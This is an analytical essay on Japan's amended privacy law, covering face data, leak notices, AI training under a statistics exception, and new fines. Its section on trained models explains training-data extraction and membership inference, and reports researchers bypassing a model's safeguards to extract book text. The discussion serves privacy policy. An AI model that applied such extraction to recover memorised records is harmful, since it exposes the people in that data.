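The legal definition builds on an older one in the Cabinet Order under the Act, which lists bodily features that computers can convert into identifying codes: DNA, the face, the iris, the voice, the way a person walks, the veins of the hand, and finger and palm prints. The Order defines the face by bone structure, skin colour, and the position and shape of the eyes, nose, mouth and other parts. Such a code counts as personal information even without a name attached.

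Article 16(5) gives special treatment to codes made from features that an organisation can capture without special technology or great expense, and without the person easily noticing. A new Cabinet Order will name the features. The government mainly has faces in mind, because a cheap camera can record them from across a street, whereas people normally notice having a fingerprint scanned. Microphones and cameras can also record voices and walking styles unnoticed, so the government could arguably add those later.

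The new rules cover a shop camera that turns each face into a code and compares it with a database of suspected shoplifters. They do not cover ordinary photographs or systems that only measure how crowded a station is.

Organisations may still collect facial-feature data without consent. Under Article 21-2, however, they must first notify people of the following, or make it easy for them to find:

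1. the organisation's name and address, and the name of its head
2. the fact that it handles facial-feature data
3. its purpose
4. the physical features that it converts into a code
5. how to ask to see the data or stop its use.

Under the old law, a company didn't have to post its purpose for using personal data or its request procedures on its website, as long as it supplied them when someone asked. The Commission's 2023 guidance on facial recognition cameras called it only "desirable" to put up a sign with the operator's name, the purpose and a contact point. The government now plans to use Commission rules to require signs at the entrances of places with such cameras. Both Diet committees wanted clear signs near the cameras, and the upper house committee also wanted them where the people being scanned would notice them. Watanabe warns that a sign saying "Facial recognition in use" will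 not be enough.

A shopper who reads a sign at the door learns about the scan beforehand and can go elsewhere. In a town with one supermarket, though, the shopper may have to accept the scan and ask for deletion afterwards. The hospital patient has no comparable warning.

The amendment also removes facial-feature data from the opt-out system that list brokers use. A company will need consent or another exception in the Act to share this data. The statistics exception appears to remain available, so a security firm could share facial-feature data with a developer for a general model if the project met all the conditions. Anyone in the firm's database could then tell the firm to stop, unless an exception to the stop-use right applied.

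The patient in Sendai has no such right over her epilepsy records. Uehara gives the usual reasons for treating face data separately: faces hardly change, they make people easy to track, and cameras can capture them automatically from everyone who passes. These are good reasons for strict rules on cameras, but they are less convincing as reasons to let people withdraw face data and not medical records from an AI project, since an inherited disease doesn't change either and a transfer of hospital records is just as hard to notice.

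### When a company can refuse

The right to stop a company from using facial-feature data does not apply if the person consented before the company collected it. Uehara expects offices with facial recognition gates to ask everyone they register for consent. Operators of cameras in public places can't ask everyone who walks past, so he advises them to build systems that can respond to requests. If an employee agreed to a facial recognition gate because her employer expected her to, she would lose the easier way to withdraw, although she could still use the ordinary grounds.

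Uehara identifies the same exception in the rules for children. If a company obtained the legal representative's consent before collecting a child's data, the family can't use the special right. The right is therefore narrower than Watanabe suggests when he presents it as a way for families to leave a service even after a parent has agreed. A parent who consents could have less control than one whom the company never asked. The exception also gives companies a reason to ask for consent that the Act doesn't otherwise require. Uehara says some services may have to ask parents every time if they want to avoid later requests.

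Other exceptions to the notice duty and the right to stop a use cover criminal investigations and national security. Shops' own lists of suspected shoplifters will be harder to deal with, because a request to delete a face could come from a thief who wants to return unrecognised or from an innocent customer who was wrongly listed. The guidelines should explain when a shop may refuse and how a customer can challenge a mistake.

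### Matching a face in order to delete it

Many camera systems store a facial code without a name. If a shopper asks for deletion, the company may need a new photograph of her, which it converts into a second code and compares with those in its database. In the Diet, a member of the Centrist Reform Alliance called this a paradox, because a person who wants a company to stop processing her face must first let the company process it again. Upper house members raised the same problem.

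The government replied that the company may handle the new facial data temporarily, and only to delete the old record. This reasonably answers the legal question, because a company couldn't honour most requests if the law forbade comparing the two. The extra processing is also brief if the company deletes both afterwards.

But in practice, the company could delete a stranger's record and keep the shopper's, because facial recognition makes mistakes, especially with poor images. It may also want proof that she is the person in the photograph, since someone could otherwise send in another person's picture. That proof would give her name to a company that had known her only by a code. Deletion also doesn't stop the camera from scanning her on her next visit. To recognise and ignore her, the system would have to keep her code on an exclusion list, even though she had asked the company to delete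 it. A company could avoid some of these problems by deleting the codes of ordinary visitors within minutes, which would leave little for anyone to request.

### Fewer notices after leaks

People also learn what organisations hold about them when data leaks. If the developer in the earlier example lost the patient's record, the letter notifying her of the leak might be the first she heard of the transfer. Under the old rules, an organisation that has to report a leak to the Commission must generally tell each affected person too, unless this is difficult. The amended Article 26(2) relaxes this duty for low-risk leaks.

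The change replaces a uniform duty with a judgement about risk. Watanabe lists factors such as what leaked, who received it, whether the recipient deleted it, and whether the person needs to take precautions. A file sent by mistake to a trusted business partner that confirms deletion would probably be low-risk, but a leak of names, contact details and ID numbers to unknown recipients would not. People receive fewer letters about harmless mistakes, so they may pay more attention to the letters that matter.

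However, the organisation that caused the leak decides whether the risk is low, and it has an interest in finding that it is. A person who receives no notice is unlikely to challenge the decision. Both Diet committees asked the Commission to put specific criteria in its rules to prevent abuse, and Watanabe advises companies to record their reasoning. Requiring companies to keep this record would help inspectors more than advising them to do so.

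The October draft separately proposes letting companies report small leaks to the Commission in batches instead of one at a time. According to Rijo, 84% of reports concern a leak that affected just one person, though a report about a large cyberattack can involve millions. Batching would save companies and the Commission a lot of paperwork, but would not in itself remove the duty to tell the person affected.

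The number of people affected by a leak is a poor guide to its harm. If a clinic sends a woman's new address to the violent husband she has left, the leak affects one person but could lead to her death. Reporting leaks in batches could also delay the discovery of a pattern, such as a pharmacy that repeatedly gives customers someone else's prescription. The Commission could reduce both risks by excluding leaks that involve sensitive information or possible physical danger from batch reporting.

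Large attacks have become much more common since the Diet debated these changes. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports Commission figures for 1 April to 16 October 2026. Businesses reported 2,094 incidents of unauthorised access, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year, and 830 of the 2,094 came in the first half of October. The total of about 260 million people whose data was compromised is roughly twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. It excludes financial and telecommunications firms. In late October, Kyushu University and its hospital were among the institutions that announced possible leaks, and the government said it would prepare emergency measures.

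The draft's batch reports would make little difference to attacks on this scale, and a company should struggle to call the risk low when a hacker has its data. The risk is harder to judge when the company can't tell whether the hacker copied anything. If the Commission's criteria let companies treat a lack of evidence as low risk, those with the worst records of their own systems could most easily justify not notifying anyone. Their customers would also miss a chance to get their data deleted, because a reportable leak is one of the few grounds for a stop-use request that don't require proof of a violation.

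## Whether a trained AI model can reveal personal data

The statistics exception is based on the assumption that the finished product is no longer information about any individual. This is reasonable for a table of average blood pressure by age, which doesn't include anyone's medical history. But a large language model can preserve whole passages of its training text in the billions of numbers that make it up. Deleting the original records won't protect a patient if the model can still repeat her psychiatric notes to a stranger.

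### The witnesses' objection

Expert witnesses told the Diet that training a foundation model "is not a process of anonymisation", according to Watanabe's newsletter on the debates. A foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt for many tasks. The witnesses argued that a model trained on personal information may itself be personal information. Someone may be able to restore data from the model or work out whose records it learned from.

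The newsletter describes these witnesses only as favouring caution. *Akahata* names the four who appeared before the upper house committee on 19 June 2026 (Kuroda, Gono, Ishikawa and Inatani) but does not attribute the remark to any of them. It reports that Kuroda, a professor at Kyoto University Hospital, said the exception had no benefits and that his hospital would be too afraid to provide patient data. One of his reasons was that the exception included no duty to guard against leaks. That seems mistaken, since the October draft lists such a duty for recipients. He also feared that patients and foreign research institutions would lose trust. This concern is harder to answer because a hospital cannot easily check what patient data a developer's model has retained.

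The objection is only that a developer can't cite training alone as proof that the personal information is gone. It doesn't mean that all models leak.

### What a model can keep from its training data

Memorisation happens when a model stores a passage closely enough to reproduce it. A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. Memorisation is often harmless. For example, "Take two tablets after meals" appears in thousands of clinical notes, so a model that repeats it reveals nothing about anyone. But a model that reproduces a paragraph about a named violinist's hand tremor reveals that person's health information.

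Researchers call getting memorised text out of a model "extraction". An attacker may do this deliberately, but a model can also produce memorised text by accident, for example when a doctor asks for a sample referral letter and receives parts of a real one.

Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data, even if the model never repeats it. This is possible because models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they didn't. The harm depends on the data. Learning that a model trained on someone's restaurant review matters little, but if every record came from an HIV clinic, learning that a man's record was among them reveals his diagnosis.

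A model can also infer sensitive facts about people who were never in its training data. For example, a model that has learned which purchases usually go with pregnancy can guess that a new customer is pregnant. The upper house committee mentioned this risk alongside identification, but the two need different remedies. Preventing memorisation does not stop such guesses, because they come from the general patterns that the exception allows developers to learn.

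### What recent studies found

The clearest evidence of memorisation concerns famous books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang measured how much of each book four commercial models would reproduce almost word for word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

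These results show that training doesn't always turn text into general patterns. They are weaker evidence about patient records, because copies and quotations of Harry Potter appear all over the web, so the same sentences recur many times in the training data, whereas a hospital's notes on one patient may appear only once.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Anran Li and colleagues examined models given further training on medical literature, standard medical test questions and real clinical data, including more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. They found memorisation in all three settings, at higher rates than earlier researchers had reported for general text. Some of it was useful, such as accurate recall of clinical guidelines, and some was only the standard wording of medical documents, but the models also reproduced sensitive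 clinical content.

This is closer to what Japanese hospitals might do under the exception. Watanabe and colleagues think that further training may qualify if it gives a model general knowledge of a field. However, developers often train on a small specialist collection several times at this stage, which makes memorisation more likely. A project could therefore fit the definition's description of general learning while carrying a higher risk than the original pre-training.

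Membership inference has proved much harder. Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, applied one of the strongest known methods to models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. In realistic conditions the method scored below 0.7, which means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would pick the training text less than 70% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Many of its classifications of individual texts were so unstable that they were no better than a coin toss. The method also takes a lot of computing power, since it involves training many other models for comparison.

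One reason for the weak result is that a model can memorize only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models for *How much do language models memorize?* and estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the text that developers use to train a model of that size. The model therefore retains little of the average passage. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough for about a million clinical notes of 600 words each, so a model that can't memorize all its training text could still memorize a patient's unusual case.

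The membership study supports the government, at least for large models trained on each text about once, while the medical study supports the witnesses, especially on further training with hospital records. Neither study shows what would happen with Japanese clinical notes. The government's case would be much stronger if developers trained a model on such notes, searched its output for matches with the originals and found none, even for rare diseases. Recovering a named patient's note that had appeared only once in the training data would greatly strengthen the witnesses' case. Names matter because the October draft may let providers leave them in free text, and a memorised note would then identify its patient immediately.

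### The government's reply

The government answered that the risk of anyone being identified was extremely low, because the law requires the product to be more general than even anonymised information. But the witnesses had asked whether real models meet that requirement. A model that reproduces patients' notes wouldn't meet it, but someone first has to discover that it does this.

The government also described two legal barriers. First, Commission rules will require measures to stop anyone from restoring the original data. Second, anyone who improperly restores it from a model would be acquiring personal information by improper means, which the Act already forbids. Using the restored data for another purpose would also break the exception's conditions.

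These barriers should deter a company from trying to rebuild a patient list from a purchased model. They do less to prevent accidental disclosure, since the doctor who asked for a sample letter did nothing improper. The ban on improper acquisition applies to businesses, so it may not cover a private person who experiments with a model out of curiosity. The guidelines should also make clear that honest testing is not improper restoration, because a developer can only find out whether its model leaks personal data by trying to make it do so.

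### No proof of erasure and no outside audit

According to Watanabe's July newsletter on the finished law, the government accepted that no general technique can prove that a model has completely lost the personal information it learned. It then said it would not introduce advance review or third-party audits. It will rely instead on investigations after the fact, guidelines and suitable agreements between the parties.

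The concession is a good reason not to demand proof, but audits would still be useful because an auditor could measure how often a model reproduces its training text and compare the result with a limit. The developer is in the best position to do this because it holds the original records and can check the model's output against them, which an outside attacker usually can't do.

A better argument for the government is that a compulsory review of every model would strain the Commission's limited staff and delay small projects that pose little danger, such as a model that predicts hospital bed use from daily totals. The Commission could limit the requirement to generative models trained on sensitive information.

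The October draft requires developers to delete data they no longer need, which protects people if a thief breaks in. But deletion also makes later investigation harder, because an inspector can't compare the deleted records with what the model produces. If the model produced a sentence about a woman's epilepsy, nobody could easily tell whether it came from a real patient's note or was invented. The Commission could solve this by requiring developers to test the model before they delete the data and to keep the results.

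### When reasonable measures fail

The government also told the Diet that if a developer has processed the data as required and taken reasonable technical measures, a failure to remove every link to individuals does not automatically count as a violation or lead to a fine. The answer covered failures caused by rare combinations of characteristics, by unstructured data such as free text, and by membership inference.

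Suppose the two hospital groups and the insurer follow the rules, and their developer masks names, tests the model and installs a filter. A year later, a user finds that the model describes a real patient with an unusual combination of diseases, in enough detail for her neighbours to recognise her. The developer would probably not have broken the exception's rules.

Such a rule is sensible because developers can't guarantee that a model will never reveal anything. If every failure were a violation, careful hospitals would stay away, and the exception would mostly attract developers who worry less about the law. But the definition requires a result that is not information about an individual, and the government's answer partly replaces this with a requirement to try hard enough, even though the patient in the example is just as exposed under either standard.

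The government's answer gives the Japan Association of New Economy only part of what it wanted, because it covers failures that happen despite proper measures but does not permit developers to leave traces of personal information in a model. The practical difference will depend on how much the Commission expects of developers. If a basic filter counts as a reasonable measure, they will have little reason to look for traces.

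The answer, as Watanabe reports it, covers liability but not what should happen to the model. A developer that learns of a leak should at least have to repair the model or stop offering it, even if the developer was not at fault. The Commission could add this duty to the required measures, so that a developer that ignored a known leak could no longer claim its measures were reasonable.

The upper house resolution may push the rules in this direction. Watanabe reads it as a reason for businesses to clean the data that goes into a model and also test whether the model's output can identify people or suggest sensitive facts about them. The government has also promised to give examples of technical methods in the guidelines and to use checklists.

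### Differential privacy

Among the technologies that the Diet discussed, differential privacy offers the most precise guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr means probability. ε (epsilon) limits how much the probability of any result can change when one record is added or removed, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values give stronger privacy. If both were zero, the record would make no difference, but the model couldn't learn anything from the data either.

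For example, if ε is 2, one person's record can make a given result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman's record was in the training data. If δ is ignored, studying the model could raise that to at most 88%. This is the worst case, and real attacks usually reveal much less.

Developers typically provide the guarantee by changing the training process. At each step, the program calculates how each example would adjust the model, caps the size of that adjustment, and adds random noise to the total. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of notes, but the noise mostly hides a detail that appears in only one.

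Google trained a language model from scratch in this way and described it in *VaultGemma* (2025). The model has 1 billion parameters, an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google detected no memorisation in its tests. The cost was a large loss of quality compared with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult school science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 26.5% | 38.3% |
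| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% |

Most of the science questions offer four choices, so VaultGemma did little better than guessing. Google compared the model's overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap arises because differential privacy is designed to stop a model from depending on a few examples, and many trivia answers appear in only a few places in the training text. A medical model would have the same trouble with rare diseases, where patients are easiest to identify and doctors most need help.

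The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The file of a patient with a long illness could fill ten such sequences. For all ten together, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 20, which allows a factor of about 485 million and is close to no formal guarantee. A hospital project would need to protect each patient's entire file as one record, which would require more noise or more patients. If the Commission encourages differential privacy, it should ask developers to publish what they count as one record, as well as ε and δ.

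### The other techniques in the debate

The other technologies address different parts of the problem, and several don't affect memorisation at all.

| Technique | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secure computation | Analyses data while it stays encrypted | The finished model can memorise as before |
| Federated learning | Keeps records at each hospital and shares only model updates | The finished model can still memorise, and the updates may reveal something |
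| Synthetic data | Replaces real records with artificial ones that have similar statistical patterns | The program that makes them can copy unusual real records |
| Output filters | Detect and block personal details in a model's answers | The details remain inside the model |
| Unlearning | Adjusts a trained model to make it forget chosen data | Nobody can generally prove that it has forgotten |

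Secure computation and federated learning mainly address the critics' other worry, that named records pass to a second organisation. A developer that uses either one is well protected if a training file is stolen, but it still has to test whether its model reveals personal data. In the book study, safeguards on model output limited GPT-4.1 to reproducing 4% of the novel but did not stop two of the other models from reproducing most of it.

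Watanabe recommends combining techniques at every stage. Providers would remove or disguise details before the transfer, developers would use methods like differential privacy during training, filters would check the output, and later tests would look for anything that got through. For hospital notes, removing names before training is probably the most valuable of these steps, because it reduces quality far less than differential privacy does and a memorised passage is less harmful without a name.

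### Passing the model on

Filters and later repairs work only while the developer controls the model. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can run it without the filter, and the developer can't recall the copies when it discovers a leak.

The law may treat some of these releases as transfers of data. Watanabe and colleagues warn that a developer's freedom to supply a trained model to others depends on how much of the original data remains in it and whether anyone can restore that data. If a customer could recover patients' notes from a licensed model, supplying the model might amount to passing on the notes, which the exception generally forbids. They also ask how a developer's duty to publish its plans would apply once other people reuse and redistribute an open model.

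A sensible rule would require stricter testing before a developer releases a model for download than before it offers the same model through its own website. The developer can correct a mistake on its website within hours, but a downloadable model that has memorised a patient's history may stay in circulation for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

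## Whether the new fines deter misuse

The statistics exception replaces consent with limits on use, so its safety depends partly on what a company loses by ignoring those limits. Until now companies have lost very little, because the Commission had no power to impose monetary sanctions itself, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*, and criminal penalties applied only to companies that continued a violation after an order. In its January 2026 policy direction, the Commission wrote that orders and criminal penalties have limited power to deter businesses that earn substantial sums by misusing or selling large amounts of personal information. It proposed the administrative fine as a sufficient deterrent for those businesses, so it is fair to judge the fine by whether it deters them.

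### Which violations can lead to a fine

Articles 148-3 to 148-17 set up the system, and Article 148-3 names four kinds of conduct. The examples in the table are invented.

| Conduct | Rule broken | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving personal information to someone who is likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination, or using it at that person's request | Part of Article 19 | A list broker sells fraudsters the addresses of elderly people who live alone |
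| Collecting personal information by deception or other improper means, and then using it | Article 20(1) | A company runs a fake prize draw and uses the phone numbers in paid sales campaigns |
| Sharing personal data without consent or another legal ground | Article 27(1) | A dating site sells its members' profiles to an advertiser |
| Using or passing on data in breach of the statistics exception | Articles 30-2 and 31-3 | An AI developer sells the patient records it received for training |

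The ban on sharing without consent also protects children. The learning app, for example, could face a fine if it asked only its 15-year-old users for consent before selling their records for advertising.

Several of the amendment's other protections are not on the list of violations that can lead to a fine. A contractor that trains its own model on a client's data breaches Article 30-3, but apparently cannot be fined for that breach alone. Watanabe explains that misusing contact details and cookie identifiers cannot lead to a fine either, unless they also count as personal information. Breaches of Article 19, which bans improper use, can lead to a fine only when a third party is involved. A data firm that screens out foreign tenants at a landlord's request could therefore be fined, but a landlord who does the same with his own records could not.

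Members of the upper house complained that the list also omits use beyond the stated purpose and improper collection of sensitive information, according to Watanabe's newsletter on the debates. Because of the second omission, a developer that scrapes sensitive information without publishing the required notice may have less to fear from the fines than one that publishes it. If a developer publishes the notice, scrapes posts about people's illnesses under the statistics exception, and then uses them to target advertising for paying clients, it breaks the exception's rules and could be fined. If it does the same without publishing a notice, it can't rely on the exception, so it breaks the ordinary consent rule in Article 20(2), which is not on the list. The Commission could narrow this gap by stating in its guidelines that secret scraping of sensitive information counts as collection by improper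 means.

### Money, care, scale and harm

Conduct on the list is not enough. PwC Legal Japan sets out four further conditions:

- The company received money or something else of value for the conduct, or for stopping it.
- It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The violation affected more than 1,000 people.
- The harm to their rights was significant.

The words "for stopping it" cover, for example, a website that publishes people's old debts and charges them for removal.

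The requirement of payment could make the fine much less of a deterrent to AI misuse. If an insurer obtains hospital records to train a general model and instead uses them to turn away customers who are likely to fall ill, it may save millions of yen. But nobody has paid it to misuse the records, so there may be no payment to base a fine on. The case is harder if a company uses those records to train a model that scores individuals and sells subscriptions to it, because someone has to decide how much of the subscription income counts as payment for the violation. Watanabe describes profitable misuse as a direct target of the fine, but expects it to be difficult to work out which gains a violation caused. If subscription income didn't count, the fine would deter companies from selling the data but not from building forbidden products with it.

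A business must take reasonable care throughout the violation. The government told the Diet that the standard would depend on the size of the business, the nature and amount of the information, and how the business handles it. It also promised guidelines. PwC Legal Japan thinks the lack of a proper compliance system could be important evidence of carelessness.

The harm condition excludes minor cases. A bookshop that sells 5,000 customers' email addresses to a hotel chain without consent has broken the law, but it may escape a fine if the only result is a few unwanted advertisements. A clinic that sells the names of 5,000 patients with HIV should not escape one. The Commission's policy direction words both harm and care as exceptions, so a business escapes a fine if the harm is not great or if the business is found not to have been careless. That wording seems to help the Commission when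 the evidence is unclear.

### How much a company pays

The fine equals the money or other benefit that the company received for the conduct or for stopping it. A Cabinet Order will set the calculation method. Watanabe reports that the fine rises for a company that has already received a fine order and falls for one that reports its own violation to the Commission. He does not give either rate, so any calculation that includes them has to assume their values.

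An AI developer might receive 50,000 patient records under the statistics exception to train a general medical model, then sell them to a marketing company for 30 million yen, or 600 yen per patient. The developer would have passed on exempt data for money, the sale would affect far more than 1,000 people, and selling the records deliberately would rule out reasonable care. Medical histories are sensitive enough for the harm to be significant. If this were the developer's first violation and it did not report itself, the fine should be 30 million yen.

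If the developer sold only 900 records, it would pay no fine, even if it received the same price. It would still pay no fine if all 900 patients had HIV and the buyer planned to blackmail them, although the Commission could issue orders and prosecutors might bring charges. The threshold spares small mistakes from fines, but the number of records is a poor measure of harm. A seller might also try to avoid a fine by dividing 50,000 records into 56 batches of 900 or fewer. The guidelines should make clear that linked sales count as one violation.

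Suppose instead that the developer leaves its database open to the internet and a hacker copies all 50,000 records. There is no fine, because poor security is not on the list and nobody paid the developer. The patients could be worse off than after the sale, since the hacker may publish their records.

Providers can also be fined. In the upper house, a member asked about a provider that believed a recipient's promise to use data only for permitted AI development, when the recipient used it to profile individuals. The government answered that the provider would probably not be fined if it had taken reasonable care, but might be if it had simply accepted the recipient's explanation. If the provider were a hospital group that had charged the recipient 8 million yen, its fine would presumably be 8 million yen, however much the recipient earned from the profiles. If the hospital group had shared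 the records for free, there would apparently be no fine, however carelessly it had chosen the recipient. Free use of the recipient's finished model might count as a benefit to the hospital group, but its value would be hard to calculate.

The government's answer still gives providers that charge for data a reason to check. Under the October draft, it is only "desirable" for the parties to confirm and record the planned result and the recipient's safeguards, but a provider that skips this step will struggle to show later that it took reasonable care. Watanabe advises providers to get a written account of the recipient's purpose, data needs and systems, and to keep a record of their own review. He also recommends a contractual right to audit the recipient and regular checks that it is following its public notice.

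### Why taking the gain may leave a profit

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people who treat crime as a business decision compare what they would gain with the punishment they would face, multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Let G be the gain from a violation and p the chance that the Commission discovers it, proves it and imposes the fine. If the fine equals G, the expected profit is:

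G − pG = (1 − p)G

This is positive unless p is 1, which means the company is certain to pay. If it is caught, it ends up roughly where it started, and if it isn't, it keeps everything. To remove the expected profit, the fine would have to be at least G divided by p. For the sale of 50,000 records for 30 million yen, with illustrative chances of a fine, the results are:

| Chance of a fine | Expected profit | Fine needed to remove it |
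|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 million yen | 600 million yen |
| 20% | 24 million yen | 150 million yen |
| 50% | 15 million yen | 60 million yen |
| 90% | 3 million yen | 33.3 million yen |

Nobody knows the real chance that a seller will be caught and fined, but it is probably far below 90%. Parties don't have to file their projects with the Commission, a secret buyer has no reason to report the seller, and patients don't notice when someone copies their records. Uga thinks the Commission has too few staff to catch every violation. After the Commission discovers a sale, it must still prove who was paid, how much and for what.

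The fine is still an improvement on the old law, under which a company that stopped when ordered kept the whole 30 million yen, however likely it was to be caught. Now better detection makes violations less attractive. But as long as the fine only equals the gain, the Commission would have to catch nearly every violator to deter a company that cares only about money.

### Costs, tax and repeat violations

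The simple formula somewhat understates the fine's deterrent effect, partly because the fine appears to take what the company received without deducting what it spent. If the developer spent 6 million yen preparing and hiding the sale, its profit was only 24 million yen, and a fine of 30 million yen would leave it 6 million yen worse off. The sale would stop being worthwhile once the chance of a fine passed 80%. The Cabinet Order could weaken this effect by letting companies deduct their costs.

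The Commission's secretariat asked in its request for the 2027 tax reform, *令和９年度税制改正要望事項* (2026), that companies and sole traders not be allowed to deduct the fines from their taxable income. It said that a deduction would defeat the purpose of the system, and that fines under other laws are already non-deductible.

With an illustrative tax rate of 30%, the developer would pay 9 million yen in tax on the sale and keep 21 million. If it could deduct the fine, the fine would cost it 21 million yen after tax and return it to where it began. Without the deduction, the fine costs the full 30 million, leaving the developer 9 million yen worse off than if it had obeyed the law. The sale then stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fine reaches 70%. Denying the deduction helps deter companies that declare their income, but not a list broker that hides its sales from the tax office.

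Because repeat offenders face higher fines, an even smaller chance of being fined is enough to deter them. If the increase were 50%, the sale in the simple formula would become unprofitable once the chance of a fine passed 67%. But the increase applies only to a business that has already received a fine order. A broker might avoid it by closing the company and opening another, unless the authorities can treat the two companies as the same business.

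The reduction for self-reporting is meant to reveal hidden violations, but its effect depends on how likely companies think they are to be caught. If the reduction were 50%, the developer could report itself and pay 15 million yen, or stay silent and risk paying 30 million. Judging by money alone, it would report itself only if it thought the chance of a fine was above 50%. The reduction may work better when new managers discover an old violation and want to resolve it.

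### Reputation and other losses

A company may also lose customers, pay compensation or face criminal charges. If these losses come to L when the Commission catches it, the expected profit becomes:

G − p(G + L)

Misuse is profitable on average only when p, the chance of discovery, is below G / (G + L), where G is the gain from misuse and L is what the offender would lose on discovery besides the fine. This threshold depends heavily on the offender. Suppose a national insurer would lose 3 billion yen in business if the public learned that it had sold medical records for 30 million yen. The sale would stop making financial sense once the chance of discovery reached about 1%. The threshold would be almost the same without the fine, because a fine of 30 million yen adds very little to a loss of 3 billion.

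An anonymous list broker has no reputation to lose and may have no assets in its own name. Unless its owners fear prison, L is close to zero and the simple formula applies again. So the fine adds little to the incentives of the most cautious companies and may not deter the most determined offenders, whom the Commission had in mind.

The fine probably has the most influence on businesses between these extremes, such as a data-analysis firm that is unknown to the public but wants to keep its corporate clients. Large companies may also respond, for reasons the formula doesn't capture. Watanabe expects the fine to turn privacy from a matter for the legal department into a financial risk that directors must manage. A compliance officer can more easily persuade the board to stop a doubtful data sale if the company could lose all the income from it.

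### The exclusion of security failures

The Communist Party's group made the strongest complaint in the upper house, objecting that the fine does not cover breaches of the duty to keep data secure. According to Watanabe's newsletter on the debates, the group argued that most serious leaks result from poor security, so excluding these breaches greatly weakens the deterrent. The wave of hacking in 2026 supports this argument, because a company that had only failed to protect its data would not have faced a fine even if the system had already been in force.

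The government gave two reasons for excluding security failures from the fines. These failures range from deliberate wrongdoing to simple negligence, and the government considered it disproportionate to fine them all in the same way. It also said a fine based on the costs a company saved would be difficult to calculate.

Security failures vary widely, as do the violations that the fine already covers. If the fine were extended to them, it would still exempt companies that took reasonable care and those whose leaks affected 1,000 people or fewer or did little harm. If those conditions were not enough, the Diet could have limited the fine for security failures to companies that deliberately ignored a serious weakness, such as a hospital whose managers refused to pay for repairs after its own engineers had warned for a year that anyone could open its patient database.

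Calculating the company's gain is a more serious problem. A company that neglects security may have saved the price of some software, the salaries of ten engineers or the cost of replacing its whole computer system, and it is hard to prove what it would otherwise have bought. This matters only because the fine equals the company's gain. The GDPR sets a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its specific security duties. Regulators enforcing it can choose an amount based on the seriousness of the failure without first working out what the company saved.

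A company that fears a fine may also be slower to report a leak, or may look less hard for one. The Diet could reduce this risk with a large discount for prompt reporting. In its present form, the fine gives companies no new reason to spend money on security, so a careless company can still undercut its rivals on price, as in Uga's example.

### A "small start" and the three-year review

Opposition members in both chambers also called the fines too low and too narrow in scope. The government replied that Japan was introducing such fines for the first time and had to make a "small start". It promised to examine the amount and conditions of the fines in the reviews that the law requires every three years, and accepted that those reviews could also cover the exclusion of security failures from the fines.

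Starting cautiously has some advantages. The Commission has never calculated a fine, and early mistakes with very large sums could harm innocent companies and discredit the system. It will also learn from real cases which conditions are hard to prove. But strengthening the fines could take a long time. If the main part of the law takes effect in July 2028, the first three years will end in July 2031. The last review took 32 months from its start to the Diet vote, so a review of the same length starting then would not produce a stronger fine until 2034. Companies might then get more time to prepare.

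The government will also need better evidence than it has proposed to collect. It plans to count public notices, and it told the Diet that it would also look at how often the Commission gives guidance, makes recommendations or issues orders. The Commission's secretariat said in its tax request that it could not estimate how many fine orders there would be. If there are only two in three years, the fine may have deterred misuse, or the Commission may have missed it. The Commission could find out by inspecting a random sample of projects under the exception, including some that nobody has complained about. The results would show roughly how common violations are and how many its ordinary work fails to detect.

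In its resolution, the Diet's lower house committee asked for clear guidelines, so that businesses would not become too cautious, and for reliable calculation of repeat offenders' gains. The upper house committee made both requests in its own resolution but left the warning about caution out of its point on fines. It also asked the government to consider higher fines and to keep reviewing the conditions that limit fines in light of how the Commission uses its powers.

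### Fines in the EU, China and South Korea

Many foreign privacy laws link the maximum fine to the size of the company. In January, the lawyers Ishikawa, Kawai and Hattori (2026) pointed out in *Japan: Policy Direction for Amendment of the APPI* that Japan's fines, unlike the GDPR's, would not depend on turnover. The table applies each maximum to a company with an annual turnover of 200 billion yen that earns 30 million yen from an unlawful sale of data.

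| Law | Maximum for the gravest violations | Illustrative company |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The payment received, with an increase for repeat offenders | 30 million yen for a first violation |
| EU | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 8 billion yen |
| China | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 10 billion yen |
| South Korea | 10% of total revenue | Up to 20 billion yen |

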